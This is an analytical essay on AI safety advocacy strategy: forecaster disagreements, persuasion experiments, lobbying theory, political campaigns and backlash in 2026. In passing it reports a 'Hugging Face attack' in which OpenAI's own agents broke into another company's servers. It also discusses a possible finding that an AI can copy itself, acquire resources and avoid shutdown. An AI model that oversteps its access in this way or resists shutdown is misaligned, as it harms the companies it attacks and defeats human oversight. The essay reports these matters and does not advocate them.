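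| Forecaster | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance of the event | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned forecaster is waiting for good news, and the skeptical one for bad news. A forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances. The skeptic sees a 20 percent chance of bad news, which would raise their estimate to 3.37 percent, and an 80 percent chance of no bad news, which would lower it to 0.41 percent. The weighted average is about 1 percent. Even after bad news, the skeptic's estimate would still be far below where the concerned forecaster began.

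One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI capabilities was a strong crux, so sending these skeptics each new benchmark record is probably wasted effort. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to what they asked for, although breaking into a company's servers is different from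 an AI copying itself and evading shutdown.

Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would suggest that surprising new information had appeared, though some people may simply follow their group. Either way, an advocate may do better to persuade one person whom skeptics trust than to argue with many skeptics.

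### Neither accelerationists nor public skeptics

Most of the project's skeptics would not count as AI skeptics in the sense used here. The skeptics' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

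They therefore had more in common with optimists who expect powerful AI and slow social change than with Bender or Newport. But they were not accelerationists. Several were worried about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of a disaster that size, within a five-year period before 2100, was 1 percent, compared with 32 percent in the concerned group.

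An advocate might get such people to support safety testing without changing their estimates. The two groups also agreed more about longer periods. When asked about the next thousand years, they gave median probabilities of 30 and 40 percent for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

An investor or a newspaper columnist would probably be harder to persuade than these participants. The organizers chose skeptics partly because they were collaborative, and gave everyone an alias in the report so that nobody had to retract a public position. But superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and may resist a new argument more than most people do. The results show how far careful people moved under good conditions, but some people might move further.

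### The earlier tournament and its results so far

The skeptics came from a larger exercise in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who spent up to four months on questions about threats to humanity. The organizers designed the tournament to reward accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the participants' views barely converged and that they disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and extinction at 3 percent. The median superforecaster said 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

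Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. In the 2023 project, which was partly a test of that explanation, participants spent much more time on AI and still changed their views very little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while experts had given it 24.6 percent. Both groups were surprised when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

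A skeptic can admit to having been badly wrong about mathematics and still have a reasonable case for keeping a low estimate of extinction risk instead of deferring to the experts. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the experts were further off about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The institute also found no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of long-run risk.

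### Talks and written arguments

People who know less about the subject appear easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the extinction argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report changes in the audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

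Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
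| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 12-point rise among newcomers is approximate because people chose a bracket, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each bracket as its midpoint. Someone who went from 59 to 61 percent would count as a 20-point rise. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up, by about one bracket on average. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

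This audience was also unusual, because people chose to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and their median estimate beforehand was in the 40 to 60 percent bracket. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent on a similar question. The event had no comparison group, and listeners may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing a speaker they had come to see. Soares was also one of the two people reporting the results. They surveyed the audience only before and after the event, so they cannot say whether the change lasted a week.

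Experiments that compare people who saw a message with people who did not are better evidence, and they show smaller effects. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, only modestly raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarizes a test on about 570 people. Those who read arguments for AI risk raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 1.3 percent. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. A language model wrote this summary, so the figures may be wrong, but the effect of counterarguments would matter to advocates because real audiences hear the other side too.

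The Harvard audience became more worried even after hearing counterarguments. Soares could answer each objection as it came up, which a writer cannot do on the page. The audience may also have been more willing to accept his answers because they already found the danger plausible.

### Who moved in 2026

Optimists and skeptics both learned of the Hugging Face attack. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk also supported a slowdown. The attack, carried out by his own company's agents, is a more likely reason for Altman's change of position than new arguments. The doomers' writings had helped inspire him to found OpenAI, so he had known their case for more than a decade. New arguments are also a poor explanation for Amodei's position, because he already rated the danger high.

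Self-interest may also have led executives to support a slowdown. A laboratory that faces public anger could benefit from a slowdown that also binds its rivals, and some on the left suspect that the companies want a break from spending. The timing does not distinguish these explanations, because the attack changed both what executives knew and what the public thought of them. An advocate can learn more from what a leader gives up, because he loses money by stopping his own company's training but may give up very little by calling on the whole industry to slow down.

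Brockman seems to have stopped funding Leading the Future because OpenAI's staff revolted. Nothing suggests that he changed his mind about the danger of AI. The investors behind the network have obvious financial reasons to keep funding it.

Other people heard about the attack and saw no reason to change their minds. Kaplan still called extinction by AI a made-up risk when Mounk asked him about it. That may be stubbornness, but it can also follow from a low initial estimate of the risk. Suppose two people agree that such an attack is three times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in a world where it won't. If one initially put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, the first should go up to 50 percent and the second to only 0.3 percent. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them has grown from about 25 points to about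 50.

Prominent skeptics have mostly conceded particular claims but kept their broader views. Newport wants the companies restrained but still rejects the idea of superintelligence, and Narayanan would regulate fully automated AI research but still expects people to stay in control. Marcus has admitted being wrong about investors, but not about the limits of language models. De Neufville went furthest, changing his mind about AI's forecasting skill when the results changed.

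In these cases, as among the forecasters, results on a specific question can change a skeptic's answer to that question, but they seldom change an estimate of extinction risk that rests on many other beliefs.

### Whom lobbyists spend their time on

Political scientists noticed long ago that professional lobbyists rarely try to convert opponents and spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by legislators' shortage of time and staff. A lobbyist who specializes in a few of the many issues a legislator cares about can give her research, draft amendments, speeches and counts of likely votes, which help her do more for a cause they share.

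An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Two legislators each have 100 staff hours a month. A strong ally spends 60 of them on AI safety and a weak ally spends 10. A lobbyist can give one of them 20 hours of help. If the help simply frees up staff time, each legislator will divide the extra hours as she divides her own, so the strong ally will put 60 percent of them into AI safety and the weak ally only 10 percent. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is more like a matching grant, in which the legislator must put in her own effort to use the help. The last column assumes one hour of help for every four of hers.

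| Legislator | Hours on AI safety without help | With 20 free hours | With matched help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ally | 60 | 72 | 75 |
| Weak ally | 10 | 12 | 12.5 |

Matched help may also lead the strong ally to take time from other subjects. If she raised her own contribution to 64 hours, the lobbyist would add 16, for a total of 80, and her work on everything else would fall from 40 hours to 36. In either case, the lobbyist gets the most by helping the legislator who already cares most. An opponent would usually waste the help, because she has little use for research and speeches that promote AI safety.

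The example also shows when conversion would be worth trying. Turning the weak ally into a strong one would add 50 hours a month. If 20 hours of persuasion had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the expected gain in one month would be 5 hours, well below the 15 to 20 from matched help to the strong ally. But if the change of mind lasted five months, the expected gain would be 25 hours, and persuasion would be the better choice. Advocates therefore need to know whether an effect lasts beyond the week, which cannot be determined from the Harvard survey.

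Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change a legislator's position, and expect this when she has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt. They also argue that pressure from constituents makes a supporter work harder and may lead an undecided member to change her vote. A firm opponent will probably still vote the same way, but may do less to promote his side because voters are watching. Advocates could therefore weaken an accelerationist legislator's efforts without persuading him.

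Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) offer a rival explanation that gives more weight to competition. In *Counteractive Lobbying*, they argue that groups lobby their allies partly to undo the other side's work. As Hall and Deardorff describe the model, both sides concentrate on legislators who are close to switching and leave their safest allies alone, but they object that real lobbyists give those allies a lot of attention. Still, the counteractive model fits Marsha Blackburn's part in the fight over state AI laws rather well, since she abandoned her compromise with Cruz after critics attacked its exemptions.

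Both models fit AI less well than older issues because they assume lobbyists know roughly where each legislator stands. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to spend little time on uncommitted members, who may waste the help. On AI safety, lobbyists would then have very few members to help, since hardly any members of Congress had sponsored serious legislation by mid-2026. ControlAI's work on the bill to ban superintelligence is the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, but somebody had to interest legislators in the subject before there was a bill.

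Advocates working on a new issue therefore have more reason than lobbyists for farmers or doctors to explain their issue to uncommitted legislators. Once a legislator wants to act, practical help will probably achieve more than another argument about extinction. This includes skeptics who already support independent audits, whatever they think of superintelligence.

The models are least useful for lobbying the White House. A lobbyist in Congress can avoid an opponent and work with someone else, but when one official decides whether to approve chip exports, advocates have to persuade that official or find someone who can overrule him.

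## How engaging one side changes the other

Advocates who court or attack one side also affect how everyone else thinks and behaves, which is the spillover term in the formula above. The evidence is clearest for attacks. When Leading the Future tried to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, safety groups spent more than twice as much to help him. There is also good evidence that warnings about AI helped start some of the companies that build it. Advocates argue most about whether courting optimists puts off skeptics and whether courting populists hardens optimists, but there is much less evidence on these two spillovers.

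| Action | Possible effect on others | Main case | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning technologists about very powerful AI | Some decide to build it | OpenAI's founding | Influence documented, size of the effect unknown |
| Attacking a group | It gains money and allies | The Bores campaign | Money documented, effect on votes unclear |
| Courting optimists | Advocates look like the industry's partners | The slowdown campaign of 2026 | Accusations documented, lost support not measured |
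| Courting skeptics and populists | Optimists treat safety as a hostile cause | The September 2026 backlash | Attacks increased, but had begun earlier |
| Ignoring a group | Its claims go unanswered | e/acc | Conjecture |
| Extreme tactics | Moderates gain or lose support | The attack on Sam Altman's home | Studies of other movements only |

### The warnings that helped to start the laboratories

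*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that the safety movement inspired the companies it now wants to restrain, because it told software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and would be supremely powerful, and they responded by trying to build it. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared. By his account, both agreed that it might, and neither tried to show that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

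The histories of the three leading laboratories support him to different degrees. DeepMind, founded in 2010, got money and introductions from the movement. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to safety work, also invested early. But DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI. One of them, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

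OpenAI fits the accusation best. In early 2015 Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start the company. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public years later in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and said he would prefer someone other than Google to do it first. He accepted that AI would be powerful and important, and concluded that he should build it.

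Anthropic's founders cited concern about alignment as one reason they left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Warnings about AI therefore help explain why OpenAI gained another competitor, but not why the founders worked on AI, since they were already building advanced models. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted by Transformer, compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

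Nobody can say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Someone would probably have built similar systems without OpenAI, though perhaps later and with fewer companies racing. The AI safety movement also gained people inside AI companies, some of whom now argue for slowing down.

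### Listeners who accept half of the argument

The argument for extinction risk has two parts: AI will become extremely powerful, and people may be unable to control it. Someone who accepts only the first part has a reason to build AI quickly. Advocates run this risk most with skeptics, who need to hear about capability first, and with the many officials who count as optimists but doubt that superintelligence is coming.

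Suppose an advocate convinces ten such officials that AI will be very powerful, and six of them also accept that it is dangerous. If each worried official slows AI down as much as each unworried one speeds it up, the advocate has gained the equivalent of two allies. If each unworried official has twice as much effect as a worried one, the advocate has lost the equivalent of two allies.

Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond as the entrepreneurs did. He says that in the past hundred years, whenever the American government has become convinced that a new technology is important, it has developed the technology for military use. He predicts that if advocates persuade the government that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, the same researchers will end up doing the same work in military laboratories.

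Some safety advocates take seriously the argument that drawing governments' attention to AI would speed up capability research, and for years it was a reason to avoid talking to governments. Others reply that official attention would help safety more than capability, because safety research starts with so little funding. One critic estimated in 2025 that the world spent $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, an extra $10 billion for each would increase safety spending a hundredfold and capability spending by only 5 percent. But a government can also speed up AI without spending much, for example by approving power plants or removing legal obstacles.

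Critics also dispute his claim that a delay would help only if governments became more competent in the meantime. Many advocates want time for technical research, which accumulates even when governments get worse.

Later events give Landau-Taylor's prediction mixed support. According to The Dossier, a publication hostile to the safety movement, Trump responded to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by pushing for a faster American pace. But he dismissed the fear of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and Nvidia's chief executive had been telling him for some time how important AI was, so safety advocates may have had little to do with his enthusiasm.

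### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made an example of Bores because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025 it began opposing him in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. It modeled its campaign on that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio before he lost his seat in 2024. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with military and immigration contracts.

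Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, about 35 percent to 39 percent. The spending figures below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network) | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
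| DREAM NYC, funded partly by AI workers | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies, giving directly | For Bores | More than $450,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

The three super PACs on Bores's side spent over $19 million. Bores was already a favorite of the safety movement, so they would have spent some of this anyway. But if Leading the Future's attack prompted even 42 percent of it, the attack brought in more spending for Bores than the group spent against him. Transformer says a backlash to the attack helped increase the safety groups' spending, but doesn't say by how much.

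The effect on votes is less clear. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. On the day before the primary, the figures were 31 and 68 percent. A poll in April had Bores nine points behind, while polls in May had the two within four points, with Bores sometimes ahead. Bores gained ground during the attack, which brought him sympathetic national coverage. But he was also campaigning hard and had far more super PAC money behind him, so his rise does not show that the attack helped him.

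About two months before the vote, Leicht argued that the campaign would fail even if Bores lost, because a defeat frightens other politicians only if they are sure what caused it. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg, so an ambitious Democrat could easily blame a Bores defeat on their support. Leicht thought moderates might decide that fighting the accelerationists was a quick way to get publicity and campaign money. He also thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI regulation and brought its supporters together, while doing nothing about the populist anger that threatened the industry more.

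The counter-spending supports the part of his argument about money. His claim that moderates would become bolder is harder to test, because a legislator who drops an AI bill for fear of a super PAC is unlikely to say so. Leicht later said that some candidates were avoiding the subject of AI, which suggests that the threat sometimes worked.

Safety advocates are likely to provoke the same reaction when they attack. A campaign to make AI money politically damaging to accept gives the industry's donors a reason to give more, and it may push moderate technologists toward Leading the Future even if they dislike its methods. Leicht wants those moderates to fund a separate group that would accept some regulation. They are less likely to do so if safety groups treat everyone in the industry as an enemy.

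### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and that his post had over 115 million views by the next day.

News of earlier resignations over AI safety had spread much less widely. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to the backlash against data centers. When Hinton left Google in 2023, the public was still marveling at ChatGPT, and when two leading safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, many people saw it as an internal company matter. Public opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. On this account, much of Coxon's audience was people angry about electricity bills and construction, so populist anger would have helped safety advocates. The timing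 fits, but the Hugging Face attack was also recent and is at least as good an explanation.

The backlash against safety advocates began almost immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting it. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticized METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had appeared before the resignation, but each became much more common after it.

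Many of the loudest accounts belonged to Leading the Future, other industry-backed groups, Andreessen's investment firm, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. Johnston also found people with no known industry ties who posted heavily, and even a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

His analysis is good evidence of who took part and when. It cannot show what share of all the criticism came from the industry, because he looked for accounts that were already promoting the attacks. He also has a side in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to make AI companies more accountable.

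The critics describe the same weeks as a response to an organized campaign by the safety movement. The Dossier says that the "doomers" overreached and "awakened a sleeping giant". The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* focuses on a July letter in which 1,300 laboratory employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the letter, and the article traces their links to effective altruism through donors and past jobs. Those links show that many of the people shared funders and knew each other, but not that anyone planned the whole sequence, which began when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

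Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon feared AGI long before he joined the laboratories and timed his departure with the help of like-minded people. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades working toward AGI, accepts that the fear seems sincere. A later article, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR*, says the technology publication Pirate Wires found that a communications firm had tried to book Coxon for an interview on the day after he resigned. Asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he reportedly answered "Not at all". If the report is accurate, his denial gave opponents a reason to question his honesty, though hiring a publicist would not make his warning less true.

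The backlash is weaker evidence that outreach to the public hardened the optimists, because parts of the industry had been attacking safety advocates for much longer. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that somebody had probably paid over 80 influencers, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favored the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, describe an account called "Doomers are dumb" that appeared ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate. The account posted ordinary jokes at first, then turned to AI around the time the group began campaigning.

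Optimists' reactions also varied. Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace in the same month that the White House and Andreessen's firm attacked the idea. Coxon's resignation seems to have divided optimists more than it hardened their views, although the Hugging Face attack was already dividing them.

### Looking like the industry's partner

Safety advocates had good reason to welcome Altman's and Amodei's support for a slowdown, but their opponents cited it as evidence of a conspiracy. The Dossier argued that the two men's companies wanted a cartel. Like Andreessen, it said that regulation would shut out smaller competitors, and that the outside evaluators would come from the same San Francisco circle as the safety movement. Vice President Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation, and suggested that it might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them.

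Courting optimists therefore made advocates less credible to other optimists, as well as to the skeptics who usually make this accusation. It also caused trouble with Democrats. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had shown such interest in his race, apparently meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. People associated the companies with opposite sides of the race, but Lasher presented them as both trying to buy the same seat.

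Skeptics who call the AI safety movement part of the industry can point to past partnerships as well as to advocates' tone. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He later resigned because of a conflict of interest with Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded. According to Landau-Taylor, effective altruist conferences let AI labs recruit openly from 2015 until about 2022. These ties may also have given advocates some influence over how the companies handled safety.

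A former Biden official, quoted by Transformer, said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that each side distrusts the movement partly because of its friends on the other side. Advocates have not shown how many potential supporters they lose this way, but they could find out with a simple survey that varied only a group's funding.

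### Leaving an opponent unanswered

Advocates can avoid some of these problems by ignoring a group, but its claims may then spread without a reply. Some effective altruists thought e/acc was too small to answer, but the tech right adopted its outlook and had officials in the White House within two years. It is unclear whether a better reply would have changed this, since investors had financial reasons to want faster development.

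Leicht thinks the accelerationists are now making a similar mistake. They have put so much effort into denying that AI needs regulation that they have few proposals for regulating it. If an accident or a bad poll makes legislators act, they will use other people's proposals. He imagines a moderate candidate in a 2028 primary debate whose opponent has just called for a pause because AI threatens lives and jobs. The accelerationists have given that candidate nothing to say in reply. Safety advocates who hope to win primary voters' trust without discussing jobs or electricity prices would leave their own candidates in the same position.

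### When extreme tactics help or harm moderates

The radical flank effect is how a movement's extreme wing helps or harms its moderates. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. People read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and about another group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group stayed the same, but people supported it more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The radical tactics apparently made the moderates look more reasonable by contrast, which led participants to identify with them more.

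A survey outside the laboratory gave a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, who reported it in 2024, questioned about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This was a correlation, so something else may have drawn the same people's attention to both groups.

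The results are less encouraging for armed violence. In a 2015 study, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, some of which had armed groups fighting for the same cause. The armed groups had no consistent direct effect on whether the campaigns succeeded, but they tended to reduce the number of people who took part, which made success less likely.

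Moderates can benefit from a contrast with radicals only if the audience sees them as a separate group. Anyone who thinks the two belong to one organization is likely to blame both.

That condition was in doubt after April 10, 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Despite the condemnation, reports of his messages linked the group to the suspect, and hostile readers may not care that posting in a public forum does not make someone a representative of the group.

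The Center for AI Safety, another safety group, had already tried to protect itself from this kind of association. It parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

Some social media users outside the AI world cheered the attack on Altman's home. Their comments do not show whether support for safety groups rose or fell, so any radical flank effect in this case is conjecture. The British survey and the experiments also measured support among the public, not the reactions of the people attacked. An executive who needs guards at his house may refuse to meet even moderate advocates. Violence could then make moderates look better to voters while ending their access to the optimists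 they most want to persuade.

Opponents can also deliberately weaken the contrast between moderate groups and more radical ones. METR has worked with AI companies, which should make it look moderate beside PauseAI. But in September 2026, the accounts in Johnston's analysis attacked METR alongside the "doomer cult". If officials come to see the two groups as one movement, METR will have to answer for PauseAI's demands, and PauseAI will have to answer for METR's links to the industry.

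### How allies change the advocates

Working closely with one side may also change what safety advocates believe and whom they recruit. Some safety researchers fear that activism will damage a field built on curiosity. People who enjoy technical problems may keep looking for solutions, whereas a movement organized around opposition may start to reward pessimism. Its members might then oppose useful safety research because it makes AI companies look responsible, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. Advocates may even hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because refusing can become a test of loyalty, although one subscription makes no difference to OpenAI.

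Other advocates think this comparison is unfair because it compares research at its best with activism at its worst. Research communities can also fail, by working too slowly or by sending talented people to companies that make AI more capable. Activists have also achieved a good deal. The environmental movement, for example, helped direct large sums into clean energy. Enjoying the work is also weak evidence that it will succeed. Nobody has compared groups before and after they took up activism, so both predictions about the field's culture remain conjecture.

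Private influence can also affect a culture. In a survey of 17 safety experts conducted about two years before the attack on Altman's home, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image. According to Transformer, he said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that keep leading to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Spending less time with activists would not solve that problem.

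*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, compares AI safety advocates who take up other causes to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, but keeps tweeting about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety needs politics, including treaties and rules on computing power. It argues that safety groups should take no position on other issues, that their public figures should keep other opinions to themselves, and that advocates should cultivate supporters in both parties.

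The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue despite a message about saving the planet for everyone's children. It blames industries that deliberately presented climate policy as a left-wing hobby, and activists who helped them by commenting on every other cause. The posts that tied AI safety to the "woke left" in September 2026 look like the same tactic. But voters do not always take their views on climate from their party. One reader pointed out that about half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action.

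The rule is harder to follow in a coalition than on social media. A limit on new data centers counts as necessary politics in the essay's sense because it would restrict computing power. But a safety group that endorses the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also endorses its economic demands, and a Republican senator may reasonably ask why a group concerned about extinction is backing demands about union labor.

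Another reader replied that avoiding the left had already done more harm than joining it would have, because safety-minded people who had absorbed the left's distrust of the profit motive would have opposed the AI companies from outside instead of working for them. The essay's author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and that most lab employees are apolitical people who like interesting technology. The history of how the labs were founded partly supports both arguments. A movement with closer ties to the left might have sent fewer researchers and less money to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would hardly have stopped Thiel from investing in DeepMind or Musk from trying to beat Google.
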